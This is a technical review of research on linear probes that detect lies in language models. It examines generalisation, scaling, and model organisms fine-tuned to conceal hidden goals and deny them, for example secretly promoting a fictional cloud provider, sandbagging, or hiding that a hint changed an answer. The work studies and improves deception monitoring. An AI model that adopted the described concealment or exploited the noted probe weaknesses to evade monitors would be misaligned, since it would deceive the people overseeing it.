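*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions. Probes from layer 4 onward were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but on negated ones, those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they scored nearly every false statement as truer than the true ones. A likely reason is that early layers encode whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, which is still the case in the false statement "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

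An AUROC near 0 is more informative than one of 0.5, because it means the probe detects a strong signal that goes with the opposite label in the new data.

### A concept and a cue in the same probe

A simple model shows why the usual scaling curve can't separate the two explanations. Suppose the activations hold two signals that go with the label in the training data. One is the concept, which separates lies from honest answers by $c$ standard deviations, and the other is a surface cue, which separates them by $s$. If their noise is independent, the best linear probe weights each signal in proportion to its separation. The probe's own separation is then

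$$d_{\text{same}} = \sqrt{c^2+s^2}, \qquad d_{\text{absent}} = \frac{c^2}{\sqrt{c^2+s^2}}, \qquad d_{\text{reversed}} = \frac{c^2-s^2}{\sqrt{c^2+s^2}}$$

on data like the training set, on data where the cue is unrelated to lying, and on data where the cue goes with honesty. Converting to AUROC gives:

| Model | $c$ | $s$ | Same kind of data | Cue absent | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
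| Large, clearer cue | 1 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Large, clearer concept | 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

On familiar data, the probe's score rises from 0.84 to 0.99 for both large models. On new data, it rises for the model that represents the concept more clearly but falls for the one that represents only the cue more clearly. This second model represents the concept exactly as well as the small model does, but its probe transfers worse because the probe's training put more weight on the cue.

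### Honest text about deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on two simple datasets and tested whether they transferred to more realistic settings. In one training dataset, the model processes factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and in the other it responds to short role-playing scenarios. The test settings included one where the model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

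The probe trained on instructions reached AUROCs above 0.96 in such settings, and the threshold error in the released code doesn't affect these figures. The probe had therefore learned something that carries over from one-line facts to stories about fraud. But it also responded to scenarios that merely involve deception, and sometimes fired on completely honest responses, so part of what carried over was the topic of deception.

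Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) measured how much such probes add to a monitor that reads only text. They also built a "deception dilution" dataset that confirmed the spurious correlations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

A probe that detects the theme of deception rather than lying itself can still have a low false-alarm rate on everyday chat, because requests for recipes and summaries rarely involve secrets or a motive to lie. The false-alarm rate has to be measured on honest answers from the same settings as the lies. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) set thresholds this way, allowing false alarms on 1% of each dataset's own honest answers. At those thresholds, none of six detectors caught half the lies on any of four models.

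A scaling study can score three groups at every model size: everyday answers, honest answers in deception-themed scenarios, and lies in those scenarios. If the scores of the first two groups move apart as models grow while those of the last two stay as close as they were, the probe is getting better at recognising the theme.

### Honest answers under pressure

Natarajan and colleagues found a sharper failure with the standard instruction-trained probe on Gemma 2 9B. In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or downplay information. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

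On the part of MASK that covers known facts, this probe had an AUROC of only 0.374, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The team suggests that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, the probe detects departures from what the prompt prescribes, which usually coincide with lying but here coincide with telling the truth.

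The team then wrote honest and dishonest prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair. The results across ten datasets were:

| Probe | Mean AUROC | MASK, known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 0.689 | 0.374 |
| Single probe with the best average on validation data | 0.721 | |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.697 |

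The scores in the last row are biased upward because the team picked each winning probe on the same data used to score it. But chance doesn't explain all of the gain. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. In a separate test on synthetic examples of 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of them.

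When trained and tested on the same dataset, a probe scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A scaling study that reported only these scores could show almost no improvement with model size and would miss every failure described above.

The wording of the training prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in scores among 2,000 probes, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. The result is equally consistent with the probes detecting traces of the prompt's instruction, since the two training classes contain the same statements and differ only in the prompt.

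### Failures across kinds of lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer more broadly, with 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models wrote themselves. Its seven datasets differ in what the model lies about and why. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of them with Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic probe trained on other data, at two depths in the model, and for a probe trained on half of each test set:

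| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own properties, such as being an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe to a deeper layer improves transfer to the first dataset but reverses the ranking on the third, so a team that tuned the layer on the first would worsen transfer to the third. The last column isn't a perfect comparison, because that probe reads the model's answer to a follow-up question instead of the original response.

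A probe can score very well on the dataset in the bottom row by detecting denials. Al Zami and colleagues point out that on Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset deny knowing an answer, while most honest responses admit knowing it. Sorting responses by whether they contain a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. The score in the last column therefore doesn't prove that the activations mark these lies in a way the other probes failed to find.

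The same dataset shows that a probe's ranking can transfer even when its threshold does not. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instruction pairs and got an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.936 at layer 40. Yet with a threshold that flags 1% of everyday answers, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies. The lies generally scored higher than the dataset's honest responses, but lower than the everyday answers that set the threshold.

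Their probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others. The probes scored below chance in 6 of the 30 combinations of different training and test sets.

### Plotting both scores against model size

A single transfer failure shows that a probe isn't general, but not whether its accuracy rises with model size because of a cue. To find that out, the researcher has to plot the same trained probe's scores at each model size on held-out examples from the training datasets and on a dataset it never saw. Cooney and colleagues' rising curves, for instance, cover one kind of prompted lie, and their probes did much worse on lies that came from fine-tuning.

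*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* gives the clearest example of what the second line can add. In it, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) asked whether language models represent a writer's proficiency in a foreign language. They used seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters and 6,049 essays, graded on the standard European scale, from nine corpora in seven languages. For comparison, they trained a classifier on just three surface features: essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

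Their metric, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement with the grades and 0 for chance-level agreement, and a mistake of two levels counts four times as much as a mistake of one. With all nine corpora in the training data, the probes averaged 0.587 and the surface classifier 0.446. When the researchers trained on eight corpora and tested on the ninth, the probes fell to 0.379 and the surface classifier to 0.336, so the probes' lead shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

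The corpora provided a shortcut. Only 2 of the 806 Italian essays were above the lower intermediate level, while 373 of the 488 essays in one English corpus were. A probe that detects Italian can rule out the higher levels without measuring the quality of the writing. Pooling deception datasets creates the same weakness if some contain a larger share of lies than others.

The three Qwen3 models differ in size but share an architecture and training data, which makes them a good test of scale:

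| Model | Familiar, best layer | Unseen, best layer | Gap | Familiar, all layers | Unseen, all layers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.684 | 0.427 | 0.26 | 0.626 | 0.384 | 0.24 |
| 4B | 0.705 | 0.452 | 0.25 | 0.661 | 0.372 | 0.29 |
| 8B | 0.712 | 0.453 | 0.26 | 0.643 | 0.352 | 0.29 |

The 8B model is 13 times as large as the 0.6B one, but the gap between probe scores on familiar and unseen corpora is no smaller. At the best layer, both scores rise slightly and the gap stays the same. Averaged over layers, the score on familiar corpora rises and the score on unseen corpora falls, so the gap widens. Linear regression probes did unusually badly on the 8B model, but the gap still widens from 0.25 to 0.29 without them.

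The models may still have a representation of proficiency despite this result. The corpora used different grading methods, from panels of raters to the level of the student's course, so even an ideal probe would lose some accuracy on a new corpus. The surface classifier's drop of 0.11 gives a rough idea of how much harder the unseen corpora are.

### What a widening or closing gap means

If the familiar score rises while the transfer score stays flat, the improvement comes from something specific to the training data. If both rise by similar amounts, at least part of the improvement carries over to new kinds of data. A closing gap between the two scores is the best sign of a more general representation, but only if the transfer score is rising, because the gap also closes when the familiar score falls.

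AUROC cannot exceed 1, and this ceiling can reverse the conclusion about whether the gap between familiar and transfer data is growing. Suppose AUROC rises from 0.95 to 0.99 on familiar data and from 0.70 to 0.80 on transfer data, so the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.19. Measured in standard deviations, the separation between classes rises from 2.3 to 3.3 on familiar data and from 0.7 to 1.2 on transfer data, so the gap grows from 1.6 to 2.1. It is safer to report both scales and to give more weight to the transfer score than to the gap.

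Some evidence suggests that truth probes transfer better in larger models. Marks and Tegmark found in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that probes generalised better across datasets in larger Llama models. They took this as a sign that larger models represent more general concepts, since a model's greater knowledge doesn't by itself make a probe transfer better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested transfer to negated statements on six topics. The probes transferred on no topics for Llama 2 7B, four each for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. These models differ in more than size, but a surface cue that reverses under negation could not produce the improvement.

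Other results show little effect of size. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false statement and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 for both the 8B and 70B Llama base models. For the chat versions, it was 0.59 at 8B and 0.62 at 70B. Chat training lowered the AUROC by 0.12 to 0.15, while an almost ninefold increase in size changed it by at most 0.03.

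The gap can also depend more on the probe's training data than on the model. In Kumar's tests, training the probe on more varied styles restored near-perfect detection. The larger models already contained a transferable signal, but the probe had learned a different one from the narrow training set.

### Several representations or one shared cue

Failed transfer therefore doesn't rule out emergence. A model might represent bluffing, flattery and concealment in different ways, each of them real, and a probe trained on one would miss the others. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show that a probe can also miss a signal that its own training data contain. They trained a probe on role-playing lies by Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets:

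| Test data | Role-play probe | Role-play probe, selected components | Probe trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

For the middle column, they split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and searched for a small set that transferred well. Sets of 8 to 15 components were enough. The search used labels from the test datasets, so the column shows what is possible rather than what a detector would achieve on new data. The components the ordinary probe weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the role-play scenarios.

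Ying and colleagues argue from similar evidence that models have truth directions that vary in generality. Probes trained on one kind of truth were near chance on sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on all kinds together did well on each kind. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single kind fails to find it.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Factual lies might shift one entry of the activation and sycophantic lies another, with no state common to both. A probe that adds the two entries would still detect both kinds. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be such combinations. To test for a shared state, a researcher has to leave one kind of lie out of training. Al Zami and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B, and probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the one left out, compared with 0.732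 for probes trained on a single dataset. Varied training helps with kinds of lie that the probe has never seen, though the datasets may still share cues.

Ying and colleagues could also predict transfer almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$) from the similarity between a probe $w_A$ trained on one dataset and a probe $w_B$ trained on the test dataset:

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

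where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This expression equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since the second probe is nearly perfect there, agreeing with it amounts to getting the labels right. The formula is useful for comparing probes, but it can't tell whether they agree because of a concept or a cue.

Successful transfer can also mislead, because a cue that both datasets share will carry over too. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on lies about geography, science or history and tested each probe on the other two subjects. All six AUROCs were 1.000. But the lies all came from prompts that began a fiction game, while the honest answers all came from short, direct questions. Nyoma concedes that the probes may have learned to recognise the game.

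Two details make that explanation likely. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including those closest to the raw words. The model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, was also the size at which Boxo and colleagues' probe performed at chance on arguments for right and wrong answers. The tasks differ, but it would be surprising if such a small model had a mature concept of deception at every layer.

Changing the subject matter tests only whether the probe depends on it. The study also includes a bluffing game in which the model invents its own lies, and Nyoma suggests training the probe on one format and testing it on the other. Running that test at several model sizes, with honest answers included in both games, would show whether the part of the signal that transfers between formats grows with model size.

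## Comparing lies and honest statements that share the same text

Lies that come from fine-tuning are a harder test than a new subject or format, because nothing in the prompt asks for them. Cooney and colleagues ran their detectors on prompted lies and then on the 13 model organisms that they had trained to conceal something. The median scores were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
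|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, but the facts probe has a much lower balanced accuracy, probably because the team set its threshold on everyday answers. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. By that estimate, the threshold accounts for about half of the facts probe's loss. The Did-You-Lie probe is already close to 0.68, so most of its loss comes from ranking lies and honest statements less accurately.

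Either the fine-tuning or the behaviour itself could have caused the drop. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B a system prompt that stated the user's gender and told the model to deny knowing it. The facts probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68 on these prompted denials, so it fails on this behaviour even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the denials, compared with an AUROC of about 0.83 on the trained gender organisms. Cooney and colleagues attribute its lower AUROC on the organisms to fine-tuning.

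But the prompted version also puts the secret in the context, so the denial contradicts an earlier sentence there. In the trained version, the denial contradicts only what the model learned in training. The Did-You-Lie probe may have relied partly on the contradiction within the text.

### What has to differ

Researchers can rule out textual evidence by comparing lies with honest statements that use the same words. If both groups contain the same texts in the same proportions, any score computed from the text alone has the same distribution in both, so its AUROC is 0.5. This applies to scores based on length, tone or topic, and to any judge that reads only the transcript, however capable. Unlike balancing a dataset, this comparison also removes textual cues that researchers didn't anticipate.

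The difficulty is that a model's weights and context fully determine its activations. If both are identical, so are the activations, and no probe can separate the lie from the honest statement. Every same-text test therefore has to vary something, and the probe might detect that instead of the lie:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs | What the probe might detect |
|---|---|---|---|
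| Two organisms deny one goal | Form of the question and denial | Fine-tuned weights | Which organism is running |
| One organism denies its own goal and others | Weights | Topic of the question | The topic, or the effect of training on it |
| One organism serves two kinds of user | Weights and topic | One line of the system prompt | That line |
| One sentence follows many questions | Weights and reply | The question | Subject or difficulty |
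| A hint changes the model's answer | Weights, question and follow-up | The hint and the answer | Whether the answer is correct |

Natarajan and colleagues, among others, train deception probes on instruction pairs, which are a weak version of the same idea. Both halves of a pair contain the same statement, but the prompts differ, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction.

### The same denial from two organisms

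*Telling FIBS* tested its small-transformer probe on two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it. With the models' reasoning removed, the probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

All the lies come from one organism and all the honest denials from the other, so a probe that only identified the organism would separate them just as well. This probe was trained on ordinary falsehoods, so it could not have learned which organism lies. But fine-tuning could have shifted one organism's scores for a reason unrelated to lying, and with only two organisms, such a shift has an even chance of being in the direction expected from a working lie detector.

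The scoring method used in the other organism tests removes some confounds. As in the sabotage tests, it subtracts the probe's deception score for "No" from its score for "Yes", here as answers to "Did you respond truthfully?" This cancels anything that adds the same amount to both scores, whether it comes from the fine-tuning, the topic or the system prompt. Fine-tuning could still change the difference, for example by making one answer more expected than the other.

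### Different denials from the same organism

The main tests in *Telling FIBS* compare a single organism's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of other organisms' goals. The gender organism, for example, truthfully denies that it invents citations. Recognising the fine-tuned weights can't help a detector, because every example comes from the same weights. But the lies differ in topic from the honest denials.

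The eight organisms together make topic an unlikely explanation. Their goals cover seven topics, since two share the topic of gender. Suppose a probe responded only to topic and ranked the seven topics in the same order for every organism. Its AUROC would range from 1 for the organism whose goal ranked highest to 0 for the one whose goal ranked lowest. For any two topics, the lies of one organism would score above honest denials on the other topic, and the lies of the other organism would score below. With equal numbers of honest denials on each topic, the average AUROC would therefore be exactly 0.5. The actual average over the seven topics is about 0.87.

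This calculation does not rule out a subtler explanation. Fine-tuning changes a model most on the topic it was trained on, which is also the topic the model organism lies about. The probe could therefore be responding to heavily trained behaviour, whether or not it is dishonest.

### One organism with two kinds of user

The researchers built an eighth organism to separate these possibilities. Its system prompt ends with a line that marks the user as an enterprise or a free customer. For enterprise customers, the organism steers questions about graphics processors (GPUs) toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denies doing so. For free customers, it should behave like the original model. The training worked as follows:

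1. A teacher, the original model, received a system prompt with the hidden goal for enterprise customers and one without it for free customers.
2. The student received the same prompts minus the hidden goal, so only the customer line told it which case applied.
3. Training pushed the student's output probabilities toward the teacher's, including those for its reasoning.

On held-out GPU questions, the organism recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers 158 times out of 159 and never to free customers. It denied having the goal of recommending Bird Labs to both groups in all 182 interrogations that counted, so the same denial is a lie when given to enterprise customers and true when given to free customers.

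The probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.745 for free customers. The free-customer figure should ideally be 0.5, because neither group of denials contains lies. Either something other than lying raises the scores of the Bird Labs denials, or the free-tier model retains a trace of the goal. A little evidence supports the second explanation. When given a password that should unlock the secret only for enterprise customers, the organism recited the Bird Labs instructions to one free customer in 100.

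Most of the signal depends on the lie. If the scores are roughly normal, the two AUROCs correspond to separations of 3.9 and 0.9 standard deviations. Neither the topic nor the customer line alone can explain the extra 3 standard deviations, because a topic effect would be present for both kinds of customer, and the customer line is the same in both groups of each comparison. The extra separation appears only when the topic and the customer line together make the denial false.

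At a threshold that allows 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the Bird Labs denials made to enterprise customers and 2% of those made to free customers. If both figures use the enterprise threshold, as the published plot does, the AUROC for separating the two groups is at least $0.94 \times 0.98 \approx 0.92$.

This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect a trained lie without relying on the words, the topic or the identity of the organism. But it comes from a single organism that the researchers made themselves, on one base model. They suggest that the free-tier "persona" doesn't believe it has a hidden goal, which fits the result but is hard to check independently.

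### A lie detector or a belief detector

Al Zami and colleagues matched the wording even more closely. They took a dataset from *Liars' Bench* in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, and kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama 3.3 70B, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The preceding questions still differ because the model knows the answers to some and not to others.

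Those differences strongly affect the scores. The researchers scored the same replies along 1,000 random directions in the activations, and the top 2.5% had AUROCs above 0.733. With so few examples, random labels would rarely produce a score above about 0.58. The two groups must therefore differ in many ways, probably including the subject and difficulty of the questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 on this test would score lower than at least 2.5% of the random directions.

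Their most successful detector used no lies that a model had chosen to tell. They took 60 questions that a 70-billion-parameter model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places. After each question they inserted the same denials of knowledge, and they subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. The resulting "knowledge direction" gave these AUROCs on denials with matching words:

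| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper edge for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma result is based on only 34 lies. An ordinary supervised probe did about as well as the knowledge direction on Llama (0.779). The two kinds of questions used to build the direction also differ in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time.

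A probe can pass any same-text test by detecting belief rather than lies, as the knowledge direction shows. When every example contains the same statement, the label depends only on whether the model believes it. To show that a probe detects the mismatch between belief and statement, researchers also need examples with the same belief and different statements.

The scoring method in *Telling FIBS* partly does this, because it compares "Yes" and "No" after the same transcript. A signal for belief alone would add equally to both and mostly cancel. The Bird Labs organism allows a more natural test. With the right password, it admitted its goal to enterprise customers 99 times out of 100. In those replies the goal is active but the statement is honest. If the probe gave them low scores and the denials high ones, it would be detecting more than the presence of a secret.

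Al Zami and colleagues also ran the same transcripts through the original model, a control that suits any fine-tuned organism. The original model has access to any signal in the text, so a much higher score through the fine-tuned model suggests that fine-tuning added something. On Llama's version of the organism that conceals the user's gender, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.861 through the fine-tuned model and 0.629 through the original. The control is sound, but this detector is too unreliable for the comparison to show much, because random directions reached 0.824 through the fine-tuned model and the knowledge direction scored only 0.440 on Mistral's version.

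### Answers that a hint changed

The elicited-belief test in *Telling FIBS* needs no fine-tuning. It takes the exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten and adds a hint about what the answer key says. In half the examples the hint agrees with the model's earlier answer, and in the other half it made the model switch answers. *Telling FIBS* discards visible answers that mention the key and scores the claim that the model would have answered the same way without the hint.

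In one example, Qwen 3.5 397B chose option C on a question about the Palaeolithic in all ten neutral runs. When the hint gave D as the answer, the model noted in its reasoning that C was a strong candidate but concluded that it had to argue for D. In its visible answer, it defended D without mentioning the hint. The probe scored this example higher than all 197 of the model's honest examples.

The small-transformer probe did better on larger models at a fixed threshold, as it had when measured by AUROC. On all models except Qwen 2B and Nemotron 3 Nano, it caught 53% to 97% of the lies and flagged at most 7% of the honest answers. On those two models, the small-transformer and covariance probes flagged between 20% and 97% of the honest answers. When the reasoning was hidden, the linear probe caught at most 42% of the lies on any model.

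*Telling FIBS* presents this as a setting where monitors that read only text cannot work. That seems too strong because, unlike the honest texts, most of the deceptive ones presumably argue for a wrong answer, since capable models are usually right about questions they answer consistently. A reader who knows the subject can see that the answer is wrong, notice that it matches the hint, and guess that the model would have answered differently without it.

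*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes an internal feature that responds to false statements whether or not the model produced them. A probe could pass this test by using such a feature, and its accuracy might then rise with model size because larger models know more of the answers. The informative cases are those where the model consistently believes a wrong answer and the hint points to the right one. If the model switches to the right answer and denies that the hint influenced it, it has lied while answering correctly, so a detector of wrong answers would miss the lie.

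### The maths organism

The probe's AUROC on the maths organism's denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when an earlier turn showed the organism answering a maths question wrongly. The researchers think this suggests that the belief may be inactive without such an example. Similar examples raised the AUROC on all eight organisms. On the one that assumes the user is a woman, it rose from 0.81 to 0.93.

The experiment shows that context matters, but it no longer compares lies and honest statements that share the same text. The false denials now follow a visible maths mistake, while the honest denials follow an answer with no hidden behaviour. A reader who can do the maths has evidence against the false denial, so that denial is closer to the contextual falsehoods in the probe's training data. The gain could therefore come from a belief that the example activated, or from the contradiction between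 the denial and the visible mistake.

Because the organism answers maths correctly in Spanish, a cleaner test could put a correct Spanish answer in the previous turn. This would bring maths into the context without a mistake for the probe to detect. If the AUROC still rose, an activated belief would explain the rise better than detection of a mistake.

Some evidence also suggests that the belief is partly present without an example. An activation oracle applied to the original denials had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with the probe's 0.63. The activations therefore contain some signal that the probe does not detect, so a wrong label is unlikely to be the full explanation. The researchers also speculate that wording contributes. This organism's reasoning describes it as "trained to underperform", whereas the gender organisms' reasoning describes them as knowing the user's gender.

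### Why the two teams differ

Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* reports that its probes are "highly effective" on the same seven types of organism. For a direct comparison, the FIBS researchers scored their probe against honest answers to control questions, as Cooney and colleagues had done:

| Probe | Four AuditBench-style organisms | Two gender organisms | Maths organism | Median |
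|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| FIBS, small transformer | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| FIBS, linear at one layer | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

The last row gives the range over four layers. At its worst layer, the FIBS linear probe is no better than the Did-You-Lie probe, so architecture could explain the entire gap in the median. At its best layer, architecture explains just under half of the gap. Cooney and colleagues chose their layer using prompted lies, so it may not have been the best layer for trained lies.

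Training data probably explain some of the rest. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on an organism's answers about which country a city is in, under instructions to be honest or to lie, while the FIBS probes were trained on about 163,000 transcripts of many kinds. The researchers haven't separated the effect of training data from the other differences, so nobody knows how the Did-You-Lie probe would do if trained on the larger dataset.

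The probes also read different text, which matters at least as much. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the organism's yes-or-no reply to a further question, where training to deny things might distort the signal. In the comparison above, the FIBS probe reads the original denial, with the organism's reasoning still in the context. Both teams had kept only lies whose reasoning reveals the hidden goal. The FIBS probe could therefore pick up traces of an explicit plan to deny that goal, and the 0.94 doesn't come from a same-text test.

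The stricter FIBS tests hide the reasoning and add a follow-up question. On these tests, the small-transformer probe scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the gender organisms, no better than the Did-You-Lie probe. It did worse on the maths organism, at 0.63. It kept a large lead only on the four AuditBench-style organisms, where it scored 0.90 to 0.94. The comparison is rough because Cooney and colleagues used different honest examples, but it suggests the teams disagree less than their conclusions imply.

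Both teams trained a separate probe for each organism, so that choice doesn't explain the gap. One advantage of separate probes is that a probe fitted and tested on a single organism gains no accuracy by recognising that organism's weights.

### Trained lying across model sizes

None of these studies yet gives a scaling curve for trained lies. Cooney and colleagues say it is still open whether their trend for prompted lies extends to trained ones. Their model organisms all have 27 billion parameters, as do the eight in *Telling FIBS*. Newer work by Al Zami and colleagues covers four models from 24 to 72 billion parameters, but each belongs to a different family. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* trained Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, but the system prompt contains the facts they lie about, and the detector uses the original model's activations.

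The Bird Labs design would suit such a curve. A team could train the same organism at every size in one model family, confirm each time that it promotes the provider only to enterprise customers, and plot the probe's separation for enterprise and free customers. If larger models represent their own lies more clearly, the separation should grow for enterprise customers and stay small for free ones. If the probe only gets better at recognising the topic, both lines should rise together.

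## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Suppose the Bird Labs test showed what concept emergence predicts, a separation that grows with model size only when the denial is false. The larger models would then have an internal state that marks their lies, but they might produce the same lies without it. To test this, a researcher has to change the activation while the model is running and check whether the output changes. One of Harding's criteria for representation is that the model uses the state in this way.

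### Three ways to change an activation

Write $w$ for the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it, as Boxo and colleagues did when they counted deception directions:

$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w.$$

The original probe then gives every example the same score.

Repeated removal continues with newly trained probes until none of them does better than always guessing the most common label. If the $k$ directions are at right angles to one another,

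$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(w_i\cdot h)\,w_i.$$

This method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Testing whether the model uses the directions also requires feeding the altered activations back into the model, which counting them does not.

A counterfactual intervention gives the information the opposite value instead of deleting it. The researcher can push the activation by a fixed amount, $h' = h + \alpha w$, or copy the component along $w$ from the activation $h^*$ of a matched example with the opposite label:

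$$h' = h + (w\cdot h^* - w\cdot h)\,w.$$

Copying all of $h^*$, known as patching, also transfers everything else that differs between the two examples. With $h=(3,1)$, $h^*=(-2,4)$ and $w=(1,0)$, removing the component along $w$ gives $(0,1)$, swapping it gives $(-2,1)$ and patching gives $(-2,4)$.

### Amnesic probing

Researchers studying grammar were again the first to run this kind of test. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used repeated removal to delete six grammatical and related properties from the last layer of BERT, then measured how well the model still predicted the words of a text. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

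| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Starts of phrases | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Ends of phrases | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

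A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not harm the model. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

The finding about phrases is convincing, but the ranking of the other properties is less so. Each round of removal deletes as many directions as the property has labels, so removing a property with many labels deletes far more of the activation. For dependency labels, the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words, but this result is weak evidence for that. They also caution against comparing the importance of properties when the amounts removed differ.

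BERT could often rebuild deleted information. When part-of-speech information was removed from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Removing information at one layer therefore doesn't keep it from the rest of the network.

### Truth directions with equal accuracy and unequal effects

*The Geometry of Truth* applied counterfactual pushes to representations of truth. Marks and Tegmark first used patching to find where truth might be stored. They gave Llama 2 13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and copied in activations, one at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city name, the end of the statement, or the final position. At the end of the statement, the model could have gathered information about the whole sentence.

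They then pushed those activations along directions from truth probes, by an amount that made the average false statement look to the probe like the average true one. Let $PD$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ in the model's output, with $PD^+$ for true statements, $PD^-$ for false ones and $PD^-_*$ for false ones after the push. The normalised indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}.$$

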